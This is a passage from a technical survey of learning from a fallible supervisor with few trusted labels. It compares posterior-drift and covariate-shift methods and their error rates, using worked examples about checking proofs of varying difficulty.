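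Reeve and colleagues don't discuss difficulty, but the cells can be bands of difficulty if one of the features measures it. When the true labels are definite, the supervisor who is right on 95% of easy problems and 65% of hard ones now fits the model, with two cells whose slopes are 0.9 and 0.3. The supervisor who checks 20 lines of each proof also fits. On 100-line proofs, they pass every correct proof and 80% of the incorrect ones, so m is again 0.2 and the threshold is 0.9.

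A band can also be fairly wide when the truth is definite, meaning that every η_T is 0 or 1. For example, among proofs of 80 to 120 lines, the same supervisor passes 75% to 83% of the incorrect ones, depending on length, and a threshold of 90% still separates these from the correct ones. In general, a misfit below m/2 then causes no errors.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that when labels depend on who gives them, a rule that also uses information about each item's source does better than one that pools all the sources. The advantage grows with how much the sources differ. A difficulty band could serve as such information, since a student that receives the band as input can apply the right threshold for it.

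### How the thresholds are learned

The student doesn't know the cells, the thresholds, m or Δ. Reeve and colleagues' method finds what it needs in four steps:

1. For any proposed tree and set of thresholds, it classifies a solution by averaging the nearest supervisor labels and comparing the average with the threshold. It adds neighbours until the average is clearly above or below.
2. It tries different trees and thresholds, and keeps the combination that makes the fewest mistakes on half of the trusted labels.
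3. It builds a second classifier from that same half of the trusted labels, ignoring the supervisor.
4. It compares the candidates on the other half of the trusted labels and keeps the best.

The last step protects the student from a supervisor who doesn't fit the model at all, because the candidates always include the classifier built without the supervisor.

Reeve and colleagues also proved how well any method can do. If both kinds of labels are spread fairly evenly over the feature space, the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, is the smaller of two quantities. One is the familiar rate for trusted labels alone, n_T^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). The other is the sum

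(m²·n_S)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + min{(L/n_T)^((1+α)/(2+α)), (1−m)^(1+α)} + (Δ/m)^(1+α).

The first term is the error from estimating η_S. It has the same form as the ordinary rate, except that each supervisor label counts as m² of a trusted label. At m = 0.2, a million supervisor labels count as 40,000 trusted ones.

The second term is the excess error from learning the cells and thresholds. To see where its exponent comes from, suppose a misplaced threshold puts solutions with a true signal below t on the wrong side. In each band, about t^α·n_T/L trusted labels fall on these solutions, and each label is more likely to be right than wrong by a margin of about t. The student can detect the error once the number of these labels exceeds 1/t², which happens when t is about (L/n_T)^(1/(2+α)). The excess error is then about t^(1+α). The number of features d doesn't appear because the student only has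 to learn one threshold between 0 and 1 in each band.

The third term is the error that the misfit adds, and more labels don't reduce it. With α = 1 and m = 0.2, a misfit of 0.02 adds 0.01 and a misfit of 0.05 adds about 0.06. The same misfit adds more error when m is small, because the supervisor's pass rates for good and bad solutions are then closer together.

### Ten features and two features

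Take a million supervisor labels, 1,000 trusted labels, five bands, m = 0.2, Δ = 0 and α = β = 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the terms are:

| | Two features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating η_S | 0.005 | 0.171 |
| Learning five bands and their thresholds | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Total with supervisor labels | 0.034 | 0.20 |
| Trusted labels alone | 0.032 | 0.32 |

With ten features, the supervisor's labels reduce the excess error from 0.32 to 0.20. Without them, the student would need about 15,000 trusted labels to do as well. The supervisor's labels help only if there are at least about 45,000 of them, and with fewer the student does better to ignore them.

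With two features, adding supervisor labels brings no gain. A thousand trusted labels are enough to learn a function of two features fairly well, and finding five thresholds adds almost as much error as learning the function directly. Even a billion supervisor labels would hardly help, since they would shrink only the first term. Using fewer bands would help more. With a single band, the second term falls to 0.01 and the total to 0.015, about half the error from trusted labels alone.

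With a single feature, the supervisor's labels can't improve the rate under these assumptions, even with one band, because learning where η_T crosses 1/2 and learning where the supervisor's threshold lies both have the rate n_T^(−2/3). In this model, a fallible supervisor helps by reducing a problem with many features to one with a few thresholds, so the benefit is largest when there are many features.

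Using more bands fits the supervisor better but leaves fewer trusted labels in each. Suppose the right threshold climbs steadily from 50% on the easiest problems to 90% on the hardest, with m = 0.2 throughout. L equal bands leave a misfit of 0.2/L, so the second and third terms add up to (L/1,000)^(2/3) + 1/L². The sum is 0.069 for five bands, 0.056 for eight or nine, and 0.076 for twenty. The method chooses the number of bands by comparing trees of different sizes on trusted labels.

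### What remains without trusted labels

If n_T is 0, the second term becomes (1−m)^(1+α), and adding supervisor labels does not reduce it. This cap exists because a link function must stay between 0 and 1. If it rises at a rate of at least m on both sides of 1/2, its value at 1/2, which is the right threshold, must lie between m/2 and 1 − m/2. With m = 0.95, the threshold is between 47.5% and 52.5%, so the student can use 50% and make few mistakes. The cap is then 0.0025 for α = 1.

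With m = 0.2, the threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The cap is 0.64, worse than tossing a coin, so the guarantee is useless. Cai and Wei didn't need trusted labels because they assumed that the right threshold is 1/2. Reeve and colleagues drop that assumption, so they need trusted labels.

### Using the supervisor only for close calls

Fan and colleagues' rule, Transfer Around Boundary, doesn't assume a link function. It uses the trusted labels to estimate η_T. If the estimate is at least t away from 1/2, the student gives the label that the estimate implies. If it is closer, the student gives the answer of a classifier trained on the supervisor's labels. In theory, t should be a little larger than the typical error of the estimate, which is about n_T^(−β/(2β+d)).

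How well this works depends on the *ambiguity level*, A(z), which covers the problems where neither kind of label is much use. On these problems, the true signal |η_T − 1/2| is at most z, and the supervisor's signal is below Cai and Wei's floor or points the wrong way. A(z) is the average true signal over all problems, with problems outside this group counted as zero.

Under some further conditions, for instance that η_S is smooth enough, the excess error is at most about

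n_S^(−β(1+α)/(2γβ+d)) + A(2t),

and never more than about t^(1+α), which is the rate for trusted labels alone up to a logarithmic factor. The supervisor's labels therefore improve the rate if, at Cai and Wei's exchange rate, they are worth many more than n_T trusted labels, and if A(2t) is much smaller than t^(1+α).

For 1,000 trusted labels and β = 1, the first condition requires many more supervisor labels than the following:

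| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ten features | 1,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 |

The second condition concerns only problems near a tie. If a supervisor gets an entire topic backwards, so that η_S = 1 − η_T there, only the near-ties in that topic add to the ambiguity level, because the method uses the trusted labels for the clearer problems. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, η_S is always within Δ of η_T. With two features, 1,000 trusted labels, a million supervisor labels, α = β = 1 and Δ = 0.05, the excess error is about 0.0035, compared with 0.032 for trusted labels alone.

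Supervisor errors near ties may remove the benefit, but they do little harm. The supervisor from earlier who leans to one side, with k = b = 0.5, picks the wrong answer whenever η_T is between 0.27 and 0.5. However small z is, about half of the problems within z of a tie fall in this range, so A(z) shrinks no faster than z^(1+α) and the rate doesn't improve. But each mistake there adds little excess risk, and the guarantee from trusted labels still holds.

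When hard problems have definite answers, η_T is 0 or 1, so it is as far from a tie as possible where the supervisor errs. If the trusted labels give a clear estimate on these problems, the rule uses only those labels. Otherwise, it uses the supervisor's more likely answer, even in the reversed region, where that answer is wrong. With ten features and 1,000 trusted labels, the formula gives a typical estimation error of about 0.56, which is more than the largest possible signal of 0.5, so the trusted labels can't be relied on to correct the supervisor anywhere.

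In practice, Fan and colleagues advise setting the threshold t between 0.5/√n_T and 1/√n_T, which is 0.016 to 0.032 for 1,000 trusted labels. With a threshold this small, nearly every decision depends on the trusted labels, however noisy they are. They also suggest trying several thresholds and keeping the one that gives the fewest mistakes on trusted labels.

The two approaches use different information from a supervisor who passes 90% of correct solutions to hard problems and 70% of incorrect ones. Fan and colleagues' rule uses only the supervisor's more likely verdict, which is "correct" for both kinds of solution. Reeve and colleagues' method uses the pass rate, which is still higher for correct solutions.

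### Correcting the log-odds

A formula for the distortion can make trusted labels go further. Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, assume that

log-odds of η_T(x) = log-odds of η_S(x) + w·T(x),

where T(x) is a short list of d_T features and w gives their weights. T(x) might consist of a constant and the difficulty score, so that the correction changes steadily as problems get harder. The student first estimates η_S from the supervisor's labels by any suitable method. It then keeps that estimate fixed and fits only the weights, by logistic regression on the trusted labels.

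If η_S has smoothness β, the excess error is of the order

(n_S^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(d_T/n_T))^(1+α),

and Maity and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With a million supervisor labels, 1,000 trusted labels, two weights and α = β = 1, this is about 0.13 with ten features and 0.006 with two. Trusted labels alone give 0.32 and 0.032, so the supervisor's labels now help even with two features. The reason is that every trusted label contributes to estimating the weights, while only those close to a threshold help to place it. Finding two thresholds costs about 0.016 in Reeve and colleagues' rate, compared with 0.002 for two weights by themselves.

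The formula suits a supervisor whose log-odds match the experts' except for an added term that depends on an irrelevant feature. One example is a bias toward longer answers, which randomising the order of the answers can't remove. A few trusted labels are enough to estimate the size of the bias, and the student can then subtract it.

The formula doesn't suit a supervisor whose perception is duller than the experts'. When k = 0.5, the student would have to double the supervisor's log-odds, but the model only allows adding to them. The problem is worse when the truth is definite, because the log-odds of η_T are then infinite and no finite correction can be right.

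The wrong correction formula can lead to wrong decisions as well as wrong probabilities. In the earlier example, the supervisor passes 90% of correct hard solutions and 70% of incorrect ones. If 20% of hard solutions are correct, the student has learned every pass rate exactly, and the only correction is a constant, logistic regression sets that constant so that the average estimated probability is 20%. This subtracts about 2.6 from the log-odds, which gives correct solutions a probability of 40% and incorrect ones 15%. Both are below 50%, so the student rejects every solution, although a threshold of 80% on the pass rate would separate correct from incorrect solutions perfectly. Fitting a multiplier for the supervisor's log-odds along with the constant would solve this case, but it goes beyond the model that Maity and colleagues analyse.

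They tested their method on the UK Biobank, a large health database in which most participants have European ancestry, by predicting which British Asian participants would die within ten years. Starting from a model of the larger group and correcting it with data from the smaller one gave more accurate predictions than the standard baselines.

### Moving the boundary

*Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* corrects only the boundary between the two answers, not the probabilities. It assumes that the true boundary is a shifted or rotated copy of the supervisor's, apart from a small discrepancy. The method fits a support vector machine to the supervisor's labels and looks for the shift or rotation of the resulting boundary that gives the fewest errors on half of the trusted labels. It then uses the other half to choose among the moved boundary, the original one and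 a boundary learned from trusted labels alone.

If p numbers describe how the boundary moves, learning them adds a term of (p·log(n_T)/n_T)^((1+α)/(2+α)) to the error. This is Reeve and colleagues' term for learning thresholds, with p in place of L and a logarithm added. In simulations, typically with 2,000 source labels and 400 target labels, the method made fewer errors in most settings than the methods of Fan and colleagues and of Maity and colleagues. Its advantage was clearest with many features or curved boundaries. However, in two of the three designs the boundary moved exactly as the method assumes.

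Moving the boundary can help when a supervisor favors one answer, because that bias shifts the point at which the supervisor's more likely answer changes. It can't help when the supervisor is more likely to answer "correct" than "incorrect" for every solution to a hard problem, because there is then no boundary among the hard problems to move.

### Checking the supervisor's own labels

The methods so far don't require the supervisor to label the problems that have trusted labels. If a panel reviews solutions that the supervisor has already marked, the student can also see how often the supervisor errs in each direction. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* relies on this. If the supervisor passes a share ρ₀ of incorrect solutions and fails a share ρ₁ of correct ones, the right threshold for the pass rate is

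1/2 + (ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2,

which is 0.8 for ρ₀ = 0.7 and ρ₁ = 0.1.

With 100 correct and 100 incorrect hard solutions, the standard error of this threshold is about 0.03, so the estimate will almost certainly fall between the two pass rates of 70% and 90%. With only ten of each, the standard error is about 0.09, and the estimate could easily fall outside this range, in which case the student would either pass every hard solution or reject every one.

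The method therefore adds a safety margin, relabeling a solution only if the estimated pass rate is further from the threshold than the combined estimation error. It can send the remaining solutions to experts, or give them random labels that it redraws on each pass through the training data. For example, a solution with an estimated 51% chance of being correct gets the label "correct" with probability 51% on each pass. This keeps the student from learning a fixed label for a solution that is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

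If the two error rates are constant, the typical threshold error due to the trusted labels shrinks like 1/√n_T, regardless of the number of features. Estimating separate rates for five difficulty bands would keep this advantage but leave each band a fifth of the trusted labels. If the rates vary freely from problem to problem, the student has to learn two unknown functions from the few trusted labels, and most of the advantage may disappear. The method's main application is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, where software extracts many labels from health records and radiologists verify a small share.

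### Giving the supervisor less weight

Another option is to pool the trusted labels with the supervisor's but limit the supervisor's influence. Chen and Feng analyse this through *local votes*. When both kinds of labels are equally common near a problem, each kind has a vote of strength 2η − 1, and the sign of the weighted sum determines the student's answer.

For an incorrect hard solution in our example, the trusted labels average −1 and the supervisor's labels average +0.4. Their weighted average is −(1 − u) + 0.4u, where u is the total weight on the supervisor's labels, and it is negative only if u is below about 0.71. Pooling a million supervisor labels with 1,000 trusted ones at equal weight makes u about 0.999, so the student learns to pass incorrect hard solutions.

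Lowering u below 0.71 corrects this, but the supervisor's vote on incorrect solutions still favors the wrong label, so the trusted labels have to outvote it. The supervisor passes these solutions less often than correct ones, and the student doesn't use that difference, as it would with a threshold of 80%.

Chen and Feng show that this limitation can be severe when the supervisor's labels are systematically reversed. They consider support vector machines that keep the original labels but can give them any nonnegative weights. When there are at least twice as many source labels as target labels, the best such machine has an exponentially larger worst-case error than the best method overall, which can flip the source labels. This is true even if the student knows that the labels are reversed. For the supervisor who passes more incorrect hard solutions than correct ones, flipping the labels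 likewise turns a falling link function into a rising one. Once trusted labels have revealed the reversal, the student can then flip the labels and apply the thresholds.

When the source's boundary differs from the target's only by a tilt, Chen and Feng give a selector that works without knowledge of the tilt or the strength of the source's signal. It builds a classifier using the source, tests it on separate target labels, and uses the target labels alone if the classifier fails. The selector's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Even if the source is useless, the error is within a logarithmic factor of the rate for target labels alone.

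### Choosing which problems get trusted labels

All these methods take the trusted labels as given, but a student may be able to choose which problems the experts label. As we saw, the learner in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* asks the expert wherever a second classifier predicts that the weak and strong labellers disagree.

Ordinary training doesn't work for this second classifier, because whenever it misses a disagreement, the supervisor's wrong label enters the training data. If it keeps missing disagreements on the same kind of problem, more data won't correct the error. The method therefore limits missed disagreements to a small fraction of the target error. Among the classifiers that meet this limit, it chooses the one that predicts disagreement least often, since every predicted disagreement requires an expert label.

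To save more expert labels, the learner works in rounds and halves its target error each time. In each round, it keeps the candidate classifiers that still look good and ignores every problem on which they all agree. It trains the second classifier only on the remaining problems. If these are 10% of all problems, this takes about a tenth as many expert labels as training on all of them would.

How many expert labels the method saves depends on where the supervisor is wrong. In an example with linear classifiers and d features, the main term in the number of expert labels falls from about d^(3/2) to about d if the supervisor and the expert disagree on no more of the problems than the best classifier gets wrong. With 100 features, that is a tenfold reduction. If the supervisor is reliable except near the boundary, the method saves expert labels only in the early rounds. If the supervisor is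 wrong about everything, the method saves none, because it never flips a label.

The method also handles random errors poorly. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on a random 5% of easy solutions. No classifier can predict which ones, so the only way to miss fewer disagreements is to predict disagreement nearly everywhere and ask the expert each time. Averaging over similar solutions removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. This suggests first training a student on the supervisor's labels, then using the student in the supervisor's place. The remaining errors would be mostly systematic, so a second classifier would have a better chance of predicting them.

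The choice of which problems to label can also worsen the effect of a supervisor's bias. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that compare answers in place of people. Suppose a judge favours longer answers, but in the data used to check it, the longer answer is the more detailed one only half the time. In that data, the bias doesn't look like a preference for detail. If the student then selects comparisons in which the longer answer is usually the more detailed one, it will overestimate how much people value detail.

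Du and colleagues, much like Maity and colleagues, model the judge's log-odds as the human log-odds plus a weighted sum of features that describe the bias. They estimate human preferences and the judge's bias together, from the judge's labels and some trusted human ones. A comparison then gives the student little information about human preferences if the bias and the true preference would affect it in the same way. In the simplest case, with one preference feature, one bias feature and only the judge's labels, a correlation of 0.9 between the two features removes 81% of that information.

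Their method selects comparisons that separate the two effects, and prioritizes the preferences that most affect the trained model's behavior. They tested it with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. The method reduced the resulting model's average shortfall, measured against a stand-in for human preferences, by 29.1% compared with a selection method that ignored the bias but used the same final estimate. This advantage depends on knowing which features drive the bias. When the student has to learn these features from earlier data, errors in that step can make the method worse than the simpler one.

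## What if trusted labels exist only for easy problems?

A panel can check a ten-line proof in minutes, but it may need days to check a hundred-line proof, or be unable to check it. Trusted labels may therefore exist only for easy problems. The student can then measure the link function only on those problems, even though it needs it for hard ones.

This matters less when the hard problems are near-ties. Suppose the supervisor compares two answers, and trusted labels exist only where at least 80% of experts agree. The hard comparisons then have η_T between 0.2 and 0.8, so the student has to interpolate. For the supervisor whose log-odds are half the experts' plus 0.5, the student learns that g(0.2) is 0.45 and g(0.8) is 0.77. If g is increasing, the right threshold g(1/2), which is actually 0.62, must lie between these values. If η_T is spread evenly between 0 and 1, any threshold in this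 range has at most 9 percentage points of excess error.

When problems are hard because their errors are hidden, nothing on the easy side brackets the hard ones.

### Two supervisors who agree on every easy problem

Suppose two supervisors, A and B, each pass 95% of correct easy solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. On hard solutions, A passes 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the incorrect ones, and B does the opposite.

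Suppose the student finds that half of the hard solutions pass 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. The solutions with the 90% pass rate are correct if the supervisor is A and incorrect if it is B. The trusted labels on easy problems and the supervisor's labels on all problems are the same in both cases. As in the earlier comparison of two worlds with the same labels, the student does no better than a coin toss on hard solutions in at least one case, however many labels it has.

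Extending the link function from easy problems to hard ones is therefore an assumption, which the easy labels cannot confirm.

### What could justify the extension?

The simplest assumption is that the same link function holds everywhere. On the easy problems, supervisor A's link function is η_S = 0.05 + 0.9·η_T. If the student applies this to the hard solutions, it converts pass rates of 90% and 70% to η_T = 0.94 and η_T = 0.72, so it passes every hard solution, including the half that are incorrect. A student whose features record everything about a solution could detect the mistake, because η_T would then always be 0 or 1 and the formula would allow only pass rates of 5% and 95%. If the features are only a summary, the formula also allows a pass rate of 70%, so the student has no sign of a mistake.

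Another option is to assume a formula for how accuracy falls with difficulty. Suppose trusted labels cover difficulties from 0 to 0.4, and the supervisor's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% over that range. We can fit the two standard formulas for human answers, along with a version that allows for lucky guesses, so that all three pass through both points:

| Log-odds of a right answer | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 | h = 0.7 | h = 1 |
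|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | 95% | 90% | 80% | 55% | 28% |
| Ability minus difficulty, with guessing when stuck | 95% | 89% | 80% | 64% | 55% |
| Ability divided by difficulty | 95% | 87% | 80% | 73% | 68% |

At h = 0.2, the versions with and without guessing differ by 0.4 percentage points. It would take about 23,000 trusted labels at that difficulty to make this difference twice the standard error. At h = 1, they differ by 27 points, and the supervisor is usually right in only one of them.

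If the supervisor doesn't guess when stuck, the answer they are more likely to give is wrong above h = 0.76, so the student should reverse it there. If the supervisor does guess, reversing those answers makes the student wrong on the hardest 24% of problems, assuming difficulty is spread evenly. The student is wrong on the same 24% if the supervisor doesn't guess and the student fails to reverse the answers.

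The supervisor's labels on hard problems provide a partial check on its accuracy there. Suppose every solution is definitely correct or incorrect, the features are detailed, and the supervisor is equally likely to mislabel either kind. A supervisor with 28% accuracy then passes correct solutions 28% of the time and incorrect ones 72% of the time. Those two pass rates rule out an accuracy of 55%, but not 72%, which would produce the same rates with the two groups swapped. The labels therefore show how far accuracy is from 50%, but not whether it is above or below.

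A correction like that of Maity and colleagues can also extend to hard problems if its weights on features such as difficulty stay the same. Maity and colleagues do not consider a wrong link function a major concern for prediction, but their trusted labels come from the same population that the student has to judge, so the correction fits best on the problems it will be used for. A formula fitted only to easy problems doesn't have this advantage.

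A weaker assumption is that the supervisor passes correct hard solutions more often than incorrect ones. This rules out supervisor B, and if every solution is definitely either correct or incorrect, it is enough to tell which of the two groups is correct. If the assumption is false, the student gets every hard solution wrong.

### Learning from the easy problems alone

The student could instead discard the supervisor's labels on hard problems and learn only from labels on easy ones. If the easy labels can be trusted, this is a case of covariate shift, and the supervisor's mistakes on hard problems can't harm the student. But the student still needs labelled problems that resemble the hard ones.

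Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this resemblance with a *transfer exponent*, which we write as λ. For some positive constant C, every problem x that the student may have to judge, and every distance r, it requires

share of labelled problems within r of x ≥ C·r^λ·(share of problems to be judged within r of x),

where the largest possible distance is 1. If λ = 0, labelled problems are nowhere much rarer than the problems to be judged. If λ is positive, they may thin out in some places. For example, suppose the problems to be judged are spread evenly over difficulty, while the density of labelled ones is proportional to (1 − h)^λ. With λ = 1, labels are a tenth as common at h = 0.9 as at h = 0. With λ = 2, they are a hundredth as common.

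With n labels of this kind and none from the problems to be judged, the minimax rate is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d+λ)).

Thin coverage slows learning as much as λ extra features would. Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bound holds even for a student that knows exactly how both sets of problems are distributed, so collecting more unlabelled hard problems does not improve the rate.

Reeve and colleagues assume a limit on how many problems are poorly covered. To get the *lower density* at x, they divide the share of labelled problems within distance r of x by r^d, then take the smallest value over r between 0 and 1. For every positive ξ, the share of problems to be judged with lower density below ξ must be at most a constant times ξ^c. A larger *coverage exponent* c means better coverage. When the density of labels is proportional to (1 − h)^λ, c is 1/λ.

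With α = β = d = 1, the excess error from estimating the probabilities then shrinks like n^(−2c/(3c+1)), up to logarithmic factors. Leaving out constants, this gives:

| Coverage | c | Rate exponent | Excess error with 10,000 labels | Labels needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | infinite | 0.67 | 0.002 | 2.8 times as many |
| Density proportional to 1 − h | 1 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 4 times as many |
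| Density proportional to (1 − h)² | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 5.7 times as many |

These exponents come from a short calculation. Suppose η_T differs from 1/2 by about t on the hardest share t of problems, and the student doesn't know in which direction. About n·t^(1+λ) labels are for these problems, and the student needs about 1/t² of them to learn the direction. If t is slightly below n^(−1/(3+λ)), there are too few labels. A wrong guess then raises the error rate by about t on a share t of the problems, so the overall excess error is about t², or n^(−2/(3+λ)). Substituting λ = 1/c gives the exponent 2c/(3c+1).

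The two measures agree in this example but can differ sharply elsewhere. Suppose difficulty has no upper limit and follows a bell curve, and the labelled problems follow the same curve shifted toward the easy end. Kpotufe and Martinet's exponent is infinite when the curves are far enough apart, because labels become extremely rare around the hardest problems. Reeve and colleagues' condition still holds for any c below 1, whatever the size of the shift, because very few problems are that hard, but the constants get worse as the shift grows. With a shift of three standard deviations, half of the problems to be judged lie where labels are at most about a hundredth as dense as at their peak.

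If a team can get some trusted labels on hard problems, Kpotufe and Martinet's work also suggests which problems to label. Building on a method by Christopher Berlind and Ruth Urner, they have the student model request a label only for a problem that has too few labelled problems among its nearest neighbours. The student doesn't need to be given λ in advance, and it requests no labels when the existing ones cover the hard problems well enough.

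### When there is no overlap

Now suppose the labels stop completely at h = 0.4, and difficulty is one of the features. The transfer exponent is then infinite. Reeve and colleagues' condition also fails for every c, because 60% of the problems have a lower density of zero. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) explain in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* that methods which assume only smoothness learn about a problem from its neighbours, so labels on distant problems have little or no value.

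If η_T is smooth, the student can extrapolate slightly beyond the range of difficulty covered by trusted labels. If η_T is 0.9 at h = 0.4 and changes by at most 1 per unit of difficulty, it stays above 1/2 until at least h = 0.8. If it can change by 5 per unit, it is guaranteed to stay above 1/2 only until h = 0.48. This argument requires a known limit on how fast η_T changes, and labels on easy problems can't establish that limit for hard ones.

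A formula for η_T can bridge a wider gap. Wang and colleagues point out that if the truth follows a formula with a few unknown numbers, labels from anywhere can help to estimate them. This replaces an assumption about the supervisor with one about the problems. (A student's prior knowledge might play the same role.)

Leaving difficulty out of the features can also create overlap between easy and hard problems. For instance, if easy and hard proofs use the same techniques, a student that sees only which technique was used has labelled examples of every one. But how often a given technique yields a correct proof may differ between easy and hard problems, and if it does, a student trained on the easy labels will be confidently wrong about the hard proofs.

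### What the newer results change

Recent work finds that thin coverage can increase error less than these rates suggest, at least for estimating probabilities. *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (Zhou and Yang, 2025) studies regression, where the aim is to estimate a function with low average squared error. It derives the exact rate for a single feature when the density of labels falls to zero like (1 − h)^λ. With β = 1, thinning doesn't affect the rate as long as λ is at most 1.5, because squared error is averaged over all problems and few of them lie where labels are scarce.

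This doesn't remove the slowdown for classification. In the calculation above, the only near-ties were among the hardest problems, where labels are scarcest, and a wrong guess there was enough to produce the slower rate.

Zhou and Yang also show that combining two sets of labels can give a lower error than using either alone. For example, when λ = 3, with 10,000 labels concentrated on easy problems and 1,000 spread evenly, each set alone gives a squared error of about 0.01, and together they give about 0.005, ignoring constants. The evenly spread labels help where the others are scarce, and the larger set improves the estimate everywhere else. In earlier theory, which was based on the worst pair of distributions in a broad class, combining the two sets gave no better rate than using the better one.

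Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, extends the theory to difficulty without an upper limit. His measure averages p(x)^(−s) over the problems to be judged, where p is the density of the labelled ones. The coverage exponent c is essentially the largest s for which this average is finite. With n labels from the easier population only, the squared error shrinks like n^(−c) or n^(−2β/(2β+d)), whichever is slower, up to logarithms. With β = d = 1, limited coverage therefore does not slow this rate once c reaches 2/3. His assumptions exclude densities that fall to zero like a power at a single point, so Zhou and Yang's example needs a separate theory. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) also gives optimal rates for densities that approach zero and for unbounded features.

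Wang and colleagues consider hard problems that form a narrow family within a broad labelled set. Suppose the labelled problems vary in ten features, while the hard ones lie on or very near a two-dimensional surface. With β = 1, a million broad labels help about as much as 100 labels from the narrow family, provided the broad set surrounds that family.

These results reduce the harm from having few trusted labels near the hard problems, but they don't help when there are none.

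### Choosing a fixed fraction without trusted labels

The supervisor can usually label hard problems, even if no one can check the labels. Scott shows that these labels can be enough without any trusted ones if the student's task is easier than deciding whether each solution is correct. In his combined model, covariate shift with posterior drift, the supervisor may have labelled mostly easy problems while the student must judge mostly hard ones. However, the same increasing link function g must hold for all problems, easy and hard.

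As *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) explains, the model is equivalent to η_S and η_T putting all items in the same order.

The student's task is to select a fixed fraction of the solutions, say 10%, so that the selection contains as many correct ones as possible. This suits a panel that has time to review only 100 of 1,000 solutions. The argument has four steps:

1. The best selection consists of the solutions with the highest η_T. Otherwise, swapping a selected solution for an unselected one with a higher η_T would raise the expected number of correct ones.
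2. Because g is increasing, the solutions with the highest η_T are also those with the highest η_S.
3. The student can estimate η_S from the supervisor's labels.
4. It then sets the cut-off so that 10% of the new solutions have an estimated η_S above it, which requires no labels on them.

The student doesn't need g. It doesn't matter if the supervisor passes nearly everything, because the cut-off depends on the ranking, not on whether η_S is above 1/2.

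The support condition is that the new problems must not fall in regions where the supervisor has labelled nothing. The labelled problems can otherwise be distributed very differently from the new ones, although sparse labels make η_S harder to estimate. Scott proves that the share of new problems on which the student's selection differs from the best one is at most a constant times

δ^κ + √(log n / n).

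δ is the largest error in the estimate of η_S, n is the number of unlabelled new problems, and κ describes how many problems lie close to the cut-off (a smaller κ means more of them). With 10,000 new problems, the second term is about 0.03, ignoring the constant.

The supervisor's labels don't show the student how many of the selected solutions are correct. If only 2% of all solutions are correct, even the best possible selection of 10% of them is four-fifths incorrect.

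The ranking doesn't have to be perfect either. In *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, Wang and Qiao (2025) note that the order matters only across the cut-off, so swaps among the selected solutions, or among the rejected ones, do no harm. Wang and Qiao use some trusted labels from the target population to build sets of plausible labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability. In simulations with a 90% target, their sets contained the true label 90.3% of the time with estimated weights, compared with 88.5% for a method that used only the few trusted labels. Trusted labels on easy problems alone would not represent the target population.

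### How difficulty breaks the ranking

As with the hard and easy topics, a supervisor whose accuracy falls with difficulty can reverse the true order of two solutions, which Scott's model rules out. Suppose the supervisor's labels are always right on easy solutions and right about 56% of the time on hard ones, whichever label is true. An easy solution with η_T = 0.6 then has η_S = 0.6, while a hard one with η_T = 0.9 has η_S = 0.55. The easy solution therefore ranks higher under η_S, although it is less likely to be correct.

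Ranking by η_S can miss many correct solutions. Suppose there are 500 solutions to easy problems and 500 to hard ones, and the student has to select 500 in total. Ranking by η_S selects all the solutions to easy problems, of which about 300 are correct. The solutions to hard problems would have included 450 correct ones.

Within one band of difficulty, the ranking stays correct as long as the supervisor's accuracy is the same throughout the band and above one half. For example, a hard solution with η_T = 0.6 has η_S = 0.51, and one with η_T = 0.9 has η_S = 0.55. This difference is small, so the student needs about 1,400 labels on solutions of each kind for it to be twice its standard error. If accuracy on the hard band is below one half, the ranking is reversed, and the student selects the solutions least likely to be correct.

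Even with a sound ranking in each band, the student has to decide how many solutions to take from each. Taking the top half of both bands in this example yields 375 correct solutions, midway between the worst and best selections. To do better, the student needs to know that hard solutions are more often correct than easy ones, and the supervisor's labels don't show this when the supervisor's accuracy on the hard band is unknown. Finding this out takes few trusted labels. With 25 of them on randomly chosen hard solutions, the standard error of the proportion correct is about 6 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 90% from 60%.

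## Can the student's own knowledge replace these assumptions?

The rates in the earlier sections apply to a student that starts with no idea of what makes a solution correct. They allow η_T to be any function that changes gradually, including the worst case, in which a coin toss decides the right answer in each of many small regions. A large model already trained on millions of proofs may have some internal features that track correctness closely, which would rule out most outcomes of those tosses in advance.

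The difference can be enormous. Suppose a model represents each solution by 1,000 features, with β = α = 1. Ignoring constants, the rate for smooth functions gives an excess error of 0.97 after a million perfectly trusted labels, and halving it would take more than 10^150 times as many. Now suppose that a weighted sum of the features separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. The student only has to learn 1,000 weights, and a million labels reduce the excess error to about 0.001. (The linear classifier on pretrained image features was a student of this kind.)

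Prior knowledge might also help in the reversed region, where collecting more supervisor labels does not. Two different sets of answers can fit the supervisor's labels equally well there. If the student's features make only one set easy to express, the student will tend to learn that one. Whether that set is correct depends on the features, so relying on prior knowledge replaces an assumption about the supervisor with one about the student.

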